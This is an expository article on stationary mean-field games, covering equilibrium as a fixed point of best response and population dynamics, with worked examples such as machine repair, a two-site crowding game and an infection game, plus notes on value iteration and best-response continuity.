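# Stationary mean-field games: steady-state populations, best responses and equilibrium as a fixed point

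## What a stationary mean-field game is

A stationary mean-field game is a model of a very large population of similar decision-makers, or agents. Each agent has a state that changes over time, and the other agents affect it only in aggregate. In the standard example, the agents are firms in an industry. A firm's capacity or product quality rises and falls with its investment and luck, and the firm earns less when its rivals are large. The model describes the population by a single distribution, the share of agents in each state. A solution is a distribution that stays the same from one period to the next when every agent responds to it optimally. Economists, control theorists and machine learning researchers have all worked on such models, and they use several names for nearly the same concept, including stationary equilibrium, oblivious equilibrium and mean field equilibrium.

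### From many agents to one distribution

In a dynamic game with N agents, every agent is in some state s in each period, takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The usual solution concept is Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a function of everybody's current state and is optimal given the others' strategies. With many agents, that function is too large to compute. With 20 firms and 40 possible states per firm, there are 40²⁰ configurations, or about 10³². If the firms are interchangeable, so that only the number of firms in each state matters, the count drops to about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, which is still too many. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, put the memory needed to store the policy for such an industry at more than 20 million gigabytes, and they note that most industries have more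 than 20 firms. Light and Weintraub (2020), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, also object on behavioural grounds that it is hard to believe anyone with many competitors tracks the exact state of each.

The large number of agents creates this problem but also suggests a way around it. Suppose each agent is in a "high" state with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Among 20 agents, the share in the high state has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so an agent who ignored the actual count could misjudge the share badly. Among 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is under half a point. An agent in the larger population loses very little by treating the share as a known number, and its own move changes that number by at most one ten-thousandth. Its strategy can then depend on its own state alone, which in the industry above means a table with 40 entries.

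The argument needs some assumptions:

- The game has to be anonymous: rewards and transitions depend on the other agents only through the share of them in each state, and never on who is where.
- Luck has to be individual. A recession that hits every firm at once does not average out, and Light and Weintraub rule out such common shocks by assumption.
- No agent can be too big. Weintraub and colleagues give the software industry with Microsoft in it as a case where ignoring the dominant firm's state would be a poor strategy, however many small firms there are.

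Averaging makes the distribution predictable but not necessarily constant. In a new industry that firms are still entering, for example, the distribution can change along a path that everyone foresees. Stationarity is a further restriction, under which the analyst looks only for distributions that stay the same once they are in place.

### Chains, decisions and fixed points

A *Markov chain* is a random process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. An example is a machine that breaks down with probability 0.1 in any period when it works, and returns to service with probability 0.4 in any period when it is down. In a large stock of such machines, if a share b is down this period, the share down next period is 0.1(1 − b) + 0.6b = 0.1 + 0.5b.

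An *invariant distribution* of a chain is one that the chain leaves unchanged from one period to the next. In this example, 80% of the machines are working and 20% are down. Out of 1,000 machines, 80 of the 800 working ones fail each period and 80 of the 200 that are down start working again. The population is called stationary because these shares stay constant, even though individual machines keep changing state.

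A *fixed point* is a point that a map sends to itself, and b = 0.2 is the fixed point of the map from b to 0.1 + 0.5b. This map is also a *contraction*, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some constant below 1 (here exactly one half). Starting with no machines down, the share goes 10%, 15%, 17.5% and on towards 20%. Starting with all of them down, it goes 60%, 40%, 30% and also approaches 20%. On a complete space (one with no missing limit points), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any starting point converges to it. Maps that are not contractions can have fixed points too, but iteration may not converge to them. For example, the map from b to 1 − b has the fixed point ½, but iteration from 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

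A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain with actions and rewards added. For example, the owner of a broken machine might choose between an ordinary repair, which is free and works with probability 0.4, and a rushed one, which costs 1 and works with probability 0.9. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the owner chooses a policy, the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain whose transition probabilities are averages over the actions, weighted by the policy.

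The owner compares policies by *discounted value*, the expected sum of all future rewards, with the reward t periods ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 every period forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

### The two equilibrium conditions

Write μ for the population distribution, r(s,a,μ) for the reward and P(s′|s,a,μ) for the probability of moving to s′. Both may depend on μ. If today's distribution is μ and everyone uses π, then next period's distribution is

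Γ(μ,π)(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ(s) π(a|s) P(s′|s,a,μ).

An agent who uses π while the population stays at μ for ever has the value

V(μ,π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ,μ) ],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the first state is drawn from μ. The distribution inside the reward carries no time index. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, define a stationary mean-field equilibrium as a pair (μ\*, π\*) that satisfies two conditions:

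- **Optimality:** V(μ\*,π\*) = max over π of V(μ\*,π). Given the distribution, no agent can do better with another policy.
- **Consistency:** μ\* = Γ(μ\*,π\*). When everyone uses the policy, the distribution reproduces itself.

The first condition varies only the policy and holds μ\* fixed, because a single agent is assumed to have a negligible effect on the population. In the second condition, every agent uses π\*. Light and Weintraub describe the two conditions together in terms of beliefs. Each player conjectures a population distribution and optimises against it, and in equilibrium the conjecture is correct.

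One can also read the definition as a procedure. Given a distribution, one finds a best response to it, which is a policy that is optimal for a single agent who takes the distribution as permanent. One then works out the distribution that results when the whole population adopts that policy. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this procedure, a distribution that it leaves unchanged.

The machines illustrate this once their owners affect one another. Suppose they all sell into one market, so that more output lowers the price, and a working machine earns 10(1 − m) per period when a share m of machines is working. A rushed repair raises the chance of having a working machine next period by 0.5, so it is worth its cost of 1 when 0.8 × 0.5 × D exceeds 1, where D is the difference in value between a working machine and a broken one. Under ordinary repair, D equals current earnings plus 0.8 × (0.9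 − 0.4) × D, so D is current earnings divided by 0.6. The owner should therefore rush when a working machine earns more than 1.5 per period and wait when it earns less.

If owners expect 80% of machines to be working, earnings are 2, everybody rushes, and the working share settles at 90%. If they expect 90%, earnings are 1, nobody rushes, and the share settles at 80%. Neither share is an equilibrium. Ordinary repair and the 80% distribution are consistent, since the policy reproduces the distribution, but ordinary repair is not optimal at 80%. The equilibrium is at 85%, where earnings are 1.5 and owners are indifferent between rushing and ordinary repair. If one third of the owners with a broken machine rush, the average repair probability is about 0.567, and the 8.5% of machines that fail each period match the 8.5% that return. The equilibrium policy therefore has to be random, and an analyst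 who iterated the best responses would alternate between 80% and 90% and never reach 85%.

The definition varies slightly between papers, mostly without much consequence. The last step of the loop can take the population to its long-run distribution, as in the machine example, or advance it by just one period. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) iterates an operator of the one-period kind. Both versions have the same fixed points, because a distribution that stays the same for one period under a given policy stays the same in every later period under that policy. The two iterations can still behave differently away from equilibrium.

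Yardim and colleagues draw the first state from μ\*, so their optimality condition applies only in states that some agents occupy, whereas Light and Weintraub require an optimal action in every state. Both definitions give the same equilibrium distributions, because replacing a suboptimal action in an unoccupied state with an optimal one does not change the distribution.

Discounting is also optional. Więcek and Altman (2014), in *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards*, extended the theory to total and long-run average reward, and Akbaş and colleagues also use the average. Dropping discounting changes the objective in the optimality condition but not the consistency condition.

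### A constant distribution or a path of distributions

The main alternative to a stationary equilibrium is one in which the population distribution changes over time. In the finite-horizon version that Yardim and colleagues present alongside the stationary one, the modeller supplies an initial distribution μ₀ and a number of periods H. The unknowns are a path of distributions μ₁, μ₂, … and a separate decision rule πₕ for each period. The rules must be jointly optimal given the path, and the path must follow from the rules through μₕ₊₁ = Γ(μₕ,πₕ). The equilibrium is still a fixed point, but of a path of distributions instead of a single distribution.

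With 40 states and 100 periods, solving the time-varying game means finding a path after μ₀ with 3,861 free numbers, compared with 39 for a stationary distribution. The time-varying game also takes μ₀ as given, whereas in the stationary game the modeller can't choose where the population starts, because that distribution is part of the solution.

A stationary equilibrium of an infinite-horizon game is a special case of a time-varying equilibrium, because if the population starts at μ\*, the constant path satisfies every condition. It doesn't describe whether or how a population that starts elsewhere would reach μ\*. If all the machines in the example start out new, output is above its long-run level for several periods and prices are below theirs, so an owner deciding whether to rush a repair in those periods faces a different problem from the stationary one.

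Which version to use depends on the question. Benkard, Jeziorski and Van Roy (2008), in *Nonstationary Oblivious Equilibrium*, distinguish long-run quantities, which do not depend on the industry's initial state, from outcomes in the few years after a policy change, which do. For those early years, they propose an equilibrium in which every firm knows the industry's initial state but never updates that knowledge. A stationary model can compare an industry before a tax with the same industry long after it, but cannot describe the transition.

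### Where the idea came from

The discrete-time theory goes back to Jovanovic and Rosenthal's 1986 working paper *Anonymous Sequential Games* (published in a journal in 1988). It considers a continuum of players whose rewards and transitions depend on their own state and action and on the distribution of everyone else's. According to Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), who extended the result to common shocks in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the aggregate distribution evolves without randomness, which includes the case where it stays constant.

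*Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn, 1992) made the steady state the centre of attention. Hopenhayn sought to explain firm turnover. Over a five-year period, more than forty percent of manufacturing firms disappeared and were replaced by new ones, and most of the uncertainty was specific to the firm. In the model, each firm receives its own productivity shocks and leaves when its productivity falls below a cutoff, while new firms pay a fixed cost to enter. A general equilibrium is a set of infinite sequences of prices, wages, output, entry, exit cutoffs and distributions, whereas a stationary equilibrium is a single vector of the same quantities. In a stationary equilibrium, firms still enter, grow, shrink and close, but these changes offset one another in the totals.

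Hopenhayn wanted the steady state for two reasons. Earlier models of firm-level dynamics were hard even to compute in the aggregate, and a constant vector is much easier to handle. A steady state also permits clean comparisons, such as how turnover and firm sizes change when the cost of entry rises. The model's one difference from the definition above is that the total mass of firms is unknown, so the population is a measure whose total need not be 1. Its firms take prices as given, and its equilibria maximise the industry's discounted surplus, a property that should not be expected of these games in general.

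The name comes from a separate line of work in mathematics and control theory. Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, began with the stationary case. They took Nash equilibria of N players (no player gains by changing strategy alone) in long-run stochastic problems, derived the limiting "mean field" equations as N goes to infinity, and proved uniqueness results. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, explain the term by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the forces that many particles exert on one another with their average effect.

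Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, arrived at the same structure from engineering, without using a steady state. Their agents move in continuous time under random noise until a fixed final date, and the unknown is a flow of distributions over that interval. Their contribution to the stationary theory is the loop between distributions and strategies. Their "best response map" takes the flow to individual strategies, their "measure-flow inducing map" takes the strategies back to a flow, and they look for a fixed point of the two maps applied in succession.

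Weintraub and colleagues used the steady state to study real industries, which have a finite number of firms, each with a positive market share. They wanted to match data such as the number of firms and the shares of the leaders. In their oblivious equilibrium, each firm acts on its own state and the long-run average state of the industry, ignoring current information about competitors. The industry still fluctuates. In the long run, the number of firms at each quality level is a Poisson random variable, and the firms optimise against its mean. The constant distribution therefore approximates a fluctuating one. A theorem justifies this by showing that the strategies come close to Markov perfect ones as the market grows, provided that very large firms are rare enough. The amount of computation depends on the number of states a firm can be in rather than the number of firms, which makes it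 feasible to analyse industries with hundreds or thousands of firms.

The economic strands have since largely merged. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) takes the term "stationary equilibrium" from Hopenhayn. Light and Weintraub treat this concept as equivalent to their mean field equilibrium, and oblivious equilibrium as the related notion for finitely many firms.

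## Specifying the game: states, rewards, transitions and two examples

A stationary mean-field game consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward r(s,a,μ), a transition kernel P(s′|s,a,μ) and a discount factor γ. The two games below are small enough to work through by hand. The population affects an agent only through the agent's rewards in the first game and only through the agent's transitions in the second.

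### The two-site game

There are two sites, and an agent's state is the site it occupies. Each period, the agent collects a reward that depends on how many other agents are there, then picks a target site. It lands at the target with probability 0.9 and at the other site with probability 0.1, wherever it started. The discount factor is 0.9.

In the *crowding version* the reward is −μ(s), so an agent at a site with 60% of the population loses 0.6. In the *gathering version* the reward is +μ(s), and the same agent gains 0.6.

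Let m be the share of agents at site 1. Let p be the probability that an agent at site 1 targets site 1, and q the probability that an agent at site 2 does. An agent who targets site 1 with probability p lands there with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so next period's share at site 1 is

m′ = 0.1 + 0.8[mp + (1 − m)q].

In the crowding version, being at site 2 rather than site 1 is worth m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 in the current period. It has no effect on later rewards, because an agent's chance of landing at either site does not depend on its current site. Targeting site 2 instead of site 1 raises the chance of being there next period by 0.8, so its discounted benefit is 0.9 × 0.8 × (2m − 1) = 0.72(2m − 1). At m = 0.6, this is 0.144.

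If m is above ½, everyone therefore targets site 2, and next period's share at site 1 is 0.1. This differs from m, so the distribution is not an equilibrium. By the same argument, no m below ½ is an equilibrium. At m = ½ the benefit is zero, so every policy is optimal and has the value −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5. The consistency condition requires ½ = 0.1 + 0.4(p + q), or p + q = 1.

In the only equilibrium distribution, half the agents are at each site, but many policies support it. Agents can choose their target by flipping a fair coin (p = q = ½), always target their current site (p = 1, q = 0), or always target the other one (p = 0, q = 1). An even split is also an equilibrium in the gathering version, though not the only one.

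*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) uses a game similar to the crowding version. All agents start at a central point and go left or right, and each then receives a penalty equal to the share of agents on its side. The population again has to split evenly, but the first move has to be random because identical agents in the same state would otherwise all go the same way. In the two-site game, the agents already occupy different states, which is why "always stay" works.

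### The infection game

Agents are healthy or infected, and x is the infected share. A healthy agent can pay 0.2 for one period of full protection. An infected agent makes no decision and recovers with probability 0.3. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| State and action | Reward | Chance of being infected next period |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, unprotected | 0 | 0.6x |
| Healthy, protected | −0.2 | 0 |
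| Infected | −1 | 0.7 |

If a share c of the healthy agents pay for protection, next period's infected share is

x′ = 0.7x + 0.6x(1 − x)(1 − c).

If the infected share is x = 0.2 and nobody is protected, each healthy agent faces an infection risk of 0.12. Then 9.6% of the population catches the infection while 6% recovers, so the infected share rises to 23.6%. If every healthy agent is protected, the share falls to 14%.

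The infected share does not appear in the rewards. Agents care about it only because it determines their risk, and an agent who pays for protection ignores the benefit to others. *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games* (Huang and Ma, 2021) studies a related game in which each player chooses whether to make a costly effort and gains when the condition of the whole population improves.

Recovery brings no immunity in this game, so agents can be reinfected and the infection can persist. Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021), in *Dynamic population games*, point out that an epidemic eventually dies out when recovered agents become immune, so its long-run distribution is typically infection-free and may take very long to reach. The infection-free population (x = 0) is still an equilibrium here, and whether there are others depends on when protection is worthwhile. A time-varying game is better suited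 to a single outbreak. *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (2026) includes one with the same two states and a quarantine action. It starts with 1% of agents infected and runs for a fixed length of time.

### What the distribution has to record

Both games describe the population by the share of agents in each state. This is enough when other agents' actions matter only through the states they lead to. Light and Weintraub note that it is also enough when those actions affect current payoffs but nobody's future state. Prices are the usual example. The modeller solves the one-period pricing game for each distribution of firms and uses the resulting profits as the rewards.

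Some games must be specified with the joint distribution of states and actions. In Light and Weintraub's advertising model, a firm's state is its customer goodwill and its action is its advertising budget. Demand for its product rises with its own goodwill plus current spending, and falls with the average of that sum across firms. A firm's profit therefore depends on its rivals' budgets as well as their goodwill. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses the joint distribution for a similar reason in a repeated auction for advertising slots, where the state is an advertiser's remaining budget and the action is its bid. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so an advertiser needs to know its rivals' bids as well as their remaining budgets.

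Using the joint distribution adds no new unknowns to the equilibrium, because the share of agents in state s taking action a is μ(s)π(a|s). Elokda and colleagues get the same generality by letting rewards and transitions depend on the pair (μ,π). However, using the joint distribution makes the best response a function of a larger object. With 40 states and 5 actions, the joint distribution has 199 free numbers, compared with 39 for the distribution over states. I expect most modellers to prefer the smaller object unless current actions have a direct effect that they can't include in the rewards.

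Often agents respond only to an *aggregate*, a single number computed from the distribution. In a market with one price, for instance, a seller needs to know total supply but not who produces it. *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time* (Höfer, 2025) analyses households that save against fluctuations in their income. In one version of the model, government debt is the only asset and taxes pay the interest on it, so the interest rate equals total taxes divided by total wealth. Households need to know nothing else about one another. Finding an equilibrium therefore requires a search over only one number, even though wealth can take a continuum of values. One can guess an interest rate, compute how households save and the resulting distribution of wealth, and check whether that distribution implies the guessed rate.

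An aggregate also makes any two populations comparable, because either one has a higher value or they tie. Light and Weintraub use this ordering in their uniqueness proof. If rewards depend on one aggregate and transitions on another, two populations may not be comparable, because one may be higher on the first aggregate and lower on the second.

However, this restriction excludes some games. In a crowding game with three sites, for example, an agent has to know the share at each site, and no average of the shares is enough. Two-state games are unaffected, because m or x already describes the whole distribution.

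The standard theory requires rewards and transition probabilities to be continuous in whichever description the modeller picks. A toll that applies as soon as a site holds more than half the population would violate this.

### Discounted or average reward

Discounting suits agents who face an interest rate or might not be around later. The long-run average suits a system that runs for many short periods, such as traffic routing, the example used by Akbaş and colleagues. Temporary losses and delays do not affect this average. The choice between the two can change behaviour. An infection in the game above lasts 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 periods on average, so its total undiscounted cost is about 3.3. With γ = 0.9, the cost valued at the start of the illness is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 2.7, so a healthy agent has less reason to protect itself.

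The long-run average can depend on where an agent starts. If some agents get stuck for good in a bad state and others in a good one, there is no single average to maximise. Akbaş and colleagues exclude this with a *minorization condition*, under which some fixed amount of probability goes to the same next states whatever the current state, the action and the population distribution. The long-run average is then the same from every starting state.

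Both example games satisfy the condition. In the two-site game, an agent always has at least a 0.1 chance of landing at each site, which gives a common probability of 0.2. In the infection game, an agent is healthy next period with probability at least 0.3, whatever it does. We could therefore study either game under the average criterion, but we use the discounted version from here on.

### Several types of agent

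A player's state changes over time, but its *type* is permanent. Elokda and colleagues give each type a fixed share of the population and its own rewards, transitions and discount factor. Each type then has its own policy and distribution over states. Players of all types respond to the same overall population, and in equilibrium each type's distribution stays constant over time. *Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs* (2023) defines equilibrium in the same way, with one strategy per population.

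In the infection game, for example, protection might cost half the agents 0.1 and the other half 0.4. Both groups would face the same overall x but could make different decisions, so we would have to solve for two infected shares instead of one.

A modeller can save notation by treating the type as a component of the state, but only if they also fix the share of each type. Agents never change type, so any mix of types persists. Without fixed shares, the game would have a range of stationary distributions that differ only in an arbitrary mix of types.

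### Entry and exit

A fixed population is the simplest assumption, but firms close and sellers leave. There are several ways to allow for this.

If departures and arrivals balance, the total can stay at 1. In Light and Weintraub's model of an online market, a seller's state is its average rating and its number of reviews. After each review, the seller leaves with probability 1 − γ, and a new seller with no reviews takes its place. The discount factor γ is then a survival probability, so a reward t periods ahead has weight γᵗ, the chance that the seller is still there to collect it. With γ = 0.9, a seller stays for ten periods on average.

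This changes the consistency condition. If ν is the distribution of new agents over states, the population has to satisfy

μ = γ Γ(μ,π) + (1 − γ)ν.

The best response is the same as before, since a seller does not care what happens to its replacement.

Elokda and colleagues instead suggest a special state for agents who are not currently participating. Agents move in and out of this state while the total number of agents stays fixed. This is convenient when the pool of potential entrants is known.

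Neither device is suitable for finding how many firms a market will support. The total must then be an unknown, as it is in Hopenhayn's model. *Monotone solutions for mean field games master equations* (2020) gives a simple example in which agents pay to enter or leave a market, and their revenue depends only on the number of agents in it.

### Optimal from every state, or only from μ

Some definitions of equilibrium require optimality from every state, while others require it only when the initial state is drawn from μ. Both give the same equilibrium distributions.

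Let Vₛ(μ,π) be the value of starting in state s. The value of starting from μ is the weighted average Σₛ μ(s)Vₛ(μ,π). With finitely many states and actions, some policy achieves the highest value from every state at once. The average therefore reaches its maximum only if Vₛ reaches its maximum in every state with μ(s) > 0. States with μ(s) = 0 do not affect the average.

An agent that starts in an occupied state also never reaches an unoccupied one. If it could, some of the population would move there next period, and μ would not be stationary. The policy's actions in unoccupied states therefore affect neither the distribution nor the value of any agent in the population. Höfer states the corresponding equivalence for the savings model.

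For example, suppose the infection game has a free treatment that raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5, and consider the equilibrium in which nobody is infected. Refusing treatment is bad for an infected agent, but this equilibrium has no infected agents. If the definition requires optimality only from μ, every probability of refusing between 0 and 1 therefore gives a different equilibrium pair (μ,π). If it requires optimality from every state, infected agents must always accept treatment.

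A stationary strategy can be optimal for one initial distribution without being optimal for all of them, as the treatment example shows. *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (Neumann, 2019) states that the two are equivalent, which is too strong in general. The equivalence holds when agents can reach every state from every other under any policy, which the paper assumes for its main method of computing equilibria.

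The number of equilibria depends on the definition. At x = 0, the game with treatment has a single equilibrium pair if the policy must be optimal everywhere and infinitely many under the other definition, though nothing observable differs between them. Ties between actions can also produce infinitely many equilibria, even when optimality is required everywhere. The crowding game has infinitely many equilibrium policies even though agents occupy both sites. Cui and Koeppl likewise count infinitely many equilibria in their left-right game, because the agents' last action has no consequences and can be anything.

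Ties are hard to avoid when the number of actions is finite. Neumann argues that each deterministic strategy is optimal on a closed set of distributions, and that these sets together cover the space of all distributions. Because that space is connected, two or more of these sets can cover it only if some of them overlap, and more than one strategy is optimal where they do. The only exception is a game in which what is optimal doesn't depend on the distribution.

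Counting equilibrium distributions is usually more informative, and the crowding version has exactly one. In their uniqueness result, Akbaş and colleagues likewise state that the population distribution is unique, but that the policy is unique only in the states that the distribution occupies.

*A Probabilistic Approach to Discounted Infinite Horizon and Invariant Mean Field Games* (2024) calls a game "stationary" if the agent starts from a distribution that the modeller fixes in advance, and "invariant" if it starts from the equilibrium distribution. Most of the literature, including *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025), calls the second kind of game stationary.

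### A richer specification: competition in capacity

The capacity competition model in Light and Weintraub is an economic example of how these choices fit together. A firm's state x determines the most it can produce, q(x), where q is increasing, concave and bounded. Its action a is the amount it invests, at a cost of d per unit. All firms sell the same product, and production itself costs nothing.

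In an industry with a few firms, a firm might hold back output to keep the price up. With very many firms, one firm's output has no noticeable effect on the price, so each produces at full capacity. The quantity decision therefore drops out of the dynamic problem, and investment is the only action left. If p(Q) is the price when average output is Q, the reward is

r(x,a,μ) = p(Q)·q(x) − d·a, where Q = ∫ q(y) μ(dy).

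The population enters only through Q. Since Q is output per firm, the model implicitly assumes that the market grows with the number of firms.

Capacity wears out at rate δ, and investment adds k(a), where k is increasing and strictly concave. Next period's state is

x′ = ((1 − δ)x + k(a))ζ,

where ζ is a random shock, independent across firms, that takes finitely many positive values, some below 1 and some above. Suppose that δ = 0.2, that ζ is either 0.8 or 1.2, and that the firm invests enough to make k(a) = 1. From x = 10 it moves to 7.2 or 10.8.

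Light and Weintraub add two conditions that look like technicalities but have a clear purpose:

- **(1 − δ) times the largest shock is below 1.** In the example this product is 0.96. If 1 is also the most that investment can add, a firm at x reaches at most 0.96x + 1.2 next period, which is less than x once x exceeds 30. Capacity therefore stays bounded. With a largest shock of 1.3 the product would be 1.04, and a lucky firm could grow without limit.
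- **k(0) is positive.** Otherwise a firm with no capacity that invested nothing would stay at zero forever. An industry made up entirely of such firms would reproduce itself, and the long-run distribution could depend on where the industry started.

The same transitions can go with other rewards. In Light and Weintraub's second example x is the quality of a firm's product, and consumers choose among products by a standard (logit) model of demand. As the numbers of firms and consumers grow in proportion, a firm's profit before investment costs approaches

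C(x + 1)^θ / ∫ (y + 1)^θ μ(dy),

with C a constant and θ below 1. For θ = ½, a firm with quality 3 earns twice as much as a firm with quality 0, and both earn less when their rivals improve.

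## Computing the best response to a fixed population

When μ is fixed, a single agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because its rewards and transition probabilities depend only on its own state and action. Let V(s;μ) be the most that an agent in state s can expect to earn, and let Q(s,a;μ) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. These functions satisfy the *Bellman equations*:

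Q(s,a;μ) = r(s,a,μ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a,μ) V(s′;μ)

V(s;μ) = maxₐ Q(s,a;μ)

*Value iteration* solves the Bellman equations by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand sides, and using the results as the next guess. If a guess is off by at most e in every state, its average over next states is also off by at most e. Discounting reduces this bound to γe, and taking the maximum does not increase it. Each round is therefore a contraction with constant γ, and the iterates converge to the only solution.

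In the infection game with x = 0.2, an unprotected agent catches the infection with probability 0.12. If D is the difference in value between being healthy and being infected, protection is worth 0.9 × 0.12 × D = 0.108D and costs 0.2. It pays when D exceeds about 1.85. Starting from V = 0, value iteration gives:

| Round | Value if healthy | Value if infected | Difference D | Better action when healthy |
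|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Unprotected |
| 2 | −0.11 | −1.63 | 1.52 | Unprotected |
| 3 | −0.26 | −2.06 | 1.79 | Unprotected |
| 4 | −0.43 | −2.37 | 1.94 | Unprotected |
| 5 | −0.59 | −2.61 | 2.02 | Protected |
| Limit | −2 | −4.16 | 2.16 | Protected |

The values after n rounds are those of an agent with n periods left, who has less to lose from a long illness, so the computed policy in the first four rounds is to go unprotected. By the fifth round the policy is correct, although the values are still far from their limits.

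The same calculation works for any infected share x. If healthy agents buy protection, D = 0.8 + 0.63D, so D ≈ 2.16. Protection is worth buying when 0.54xD exceeds 0.2, or when x is above about 0.171.

Q determines every optimal policy, because a policy is optimal from every state exactly when, in each state, it gives positive probability only to actions that maximise Q. Neumann proves the equivalent statement that the optimal stationary policies are the mixtures of the deterministic optimal ones. These mixtures are optimal because the equation for a policy's value is linear in the action probabilities. V solves that equation for each deterministic optimal policy, so it also solves it for any mixture of them.

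### How fast Q changes with the population

For two populations μ and μ′, let d = ‖μ − μ′‖₁ be the sum over states of the absolute differences between their shares. In a two-state game, d is twice the absolute change in either state's share.

Suppose first that only rewards depend on the population, and that they change by at most L·d. Let e be the largest change in Q over all states and actions. In the Bellman equation the reward changes by at most Ld and the discounted future by at most γe. Hence e ≤ Ld + γe, which gives

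e ≤ Ld/(1 − γ).

In the crowding game, L = ½, so a one-point rise in m changes Q by at most 0.1. The actual change is at most 0.082.

If transitions also depend on the population, there is a second term. Suppose the next-state distribution changes by at most K·d in the same norm. Such a change moves at most ½Kd of probability from one set of next states to another. It therefore changes the expected future value by at most ½Kd·sp(V), where the *span* sp(V) is the gap between the highest and lowest values. The bound becomes

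e ≤ [L + ½γK·sp(V)]·d/(1 − γ).

In the infection game, L = 0, K = 0.6, and the span is D, which is at most 1/0.37 ≈ 2.70. A rise of one percentage point in the infected share therefore changes Q by at most 0.146. The bound is tight because a healthy agent's value falls at exactly this rate when x = 0.

*Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2020) also bounds the span sp(V). If a change in the agent's own state changes its reward by at most L and its next-state distribution by at most K, then sp(V) ≤ L + ½γK·sp(V), so sp(V) ≤ L/(1 − ½γK). Substituting this bound gives e ≤ Ld/[(1 − γ)(1 − ½γK)].

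### Why the policy can jump

In the crowding game, the difference between the two actions is

Q(s,1;m) − Q(s,2;m) = 0.72(1 − 2m).

This changes smoothly with m, but the best response does not. At m = 0.499, site 1 is better by 0.00144 and everyone targets it, while at m = 0.501, site 2 is better by the same amount and everyone targets site 2. An agent who chooses the wrong site loses almost nothing, yet the switch changes next period's share at site 1 from 0.9 to 0.1. A single-agent problem has no such feedback. Anahtarci and colleagues point out that their method for mean-field games needs the optimal policy to vary smoothly, whereas standard algorithms such as value iteration do not.

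Because every policy is optimal at m = ½, the best-response map must be *set-valued*, assigning to each μ the set of all optimal policies. The optimal probability of targeting site 1 is 1 when m < ½, any value from 0 to 1 when m = ½, and 0 when m > ½.

The vertical piece makes the graph *closed*, meaning that if populations μₙ converge to μ, and policies πₙ that are optimal for them converge to π, then π is optimal for μ. Any action that π uses is also used by πₙ for large n, so its Q-value is at least as high as that of every other action. Q is continuous in μ, so the same inequalities hold in the limit. Light and Weintraub obtain the corresponding property for compact state spaces from the maximum theorem, a standard result on how optimal choices vary with parameters. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is used to prove that an equilibrium exists, requires a closed graph and convex sets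 of responses.

Choosing only one optimal action for each μ can rule out the equilibrium. Suppose we break ties in favour of site 1. At m = ½ everyone then targets site 1, so its share next period is 0.9. No distribution maps to itself under this rule, although the game has an equilibrium at ½.

Giving tied actions equal probability works here because the game is symmetric. It fails in the machine-repair example, where one third of the owners with a broken machine must rush. It also doesn't remove the jump. Guo and colleagues note that the rule gives probabilities (½, ½) when the actions have values (1, 1), but (1, 0) when the values are (1, 1 − ε), for any ε > 0.

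Cui and Koeppl prove a general version for finite-horizon games. If a selection rule can produce only finitely many policies, the resulting map from populations to populations is either constant or not Lipschitz. The argument uses the fact that a continuous map from a connected set to a finite set must be constant. For stationary games, the same argument shows that a deterministic best response either never changes with μ or jumps somewhere. A randomised selection can avoid the jump only if agents are indifferent between actions across a range of populations, so that the policy can change gradually over that range.

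This is a problem for results that assume a Lipschitz best response, such as Guo and colleagues' existence and uniqueness theorem. Few interesting games with finitely many actions satisfy this assumption.

### Concavity in a continuous action

A firm that chooses how much to invest often has a single best choice. Light and Weintraub give sufficient conditions for the best choice to be unique. The reward must be strictly concave in the action, jointly concave in state and action, and increasing in the state. Next period's state must increase with the current one and be concave in state and action, and the set of feasible actions must be convex and grow with the state. The objective is then strictly concave in the action, so it has only one maximiser. If the action sets are compact, a single-valued response with a closed graph is continuous.

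In the capacity model the cost of investment is linear, but the strictly concave k(a) still makes the best response unique as long as additional capacity is always valuable. Light and Weintraub want a single best response because the applied literature restricts firms to pure strategies. If two investment levels were equally good and firms could not mix between them, the set of best responses would not be convex.

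A continuous response can still be arbitrarily steep. To bound its slope, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2019), in *Value Iteration Algorithm for Mean-field Games*, assume *strong* concavity, meaning that the objective curves downward at a rate of at least some κ > 0. (They work with costs, so their condition is strong convexity.) If a change of d in the population also changes the objective's gradient by at most Gd, including the effect through V, then the best action moves by at most (G/κ)d.

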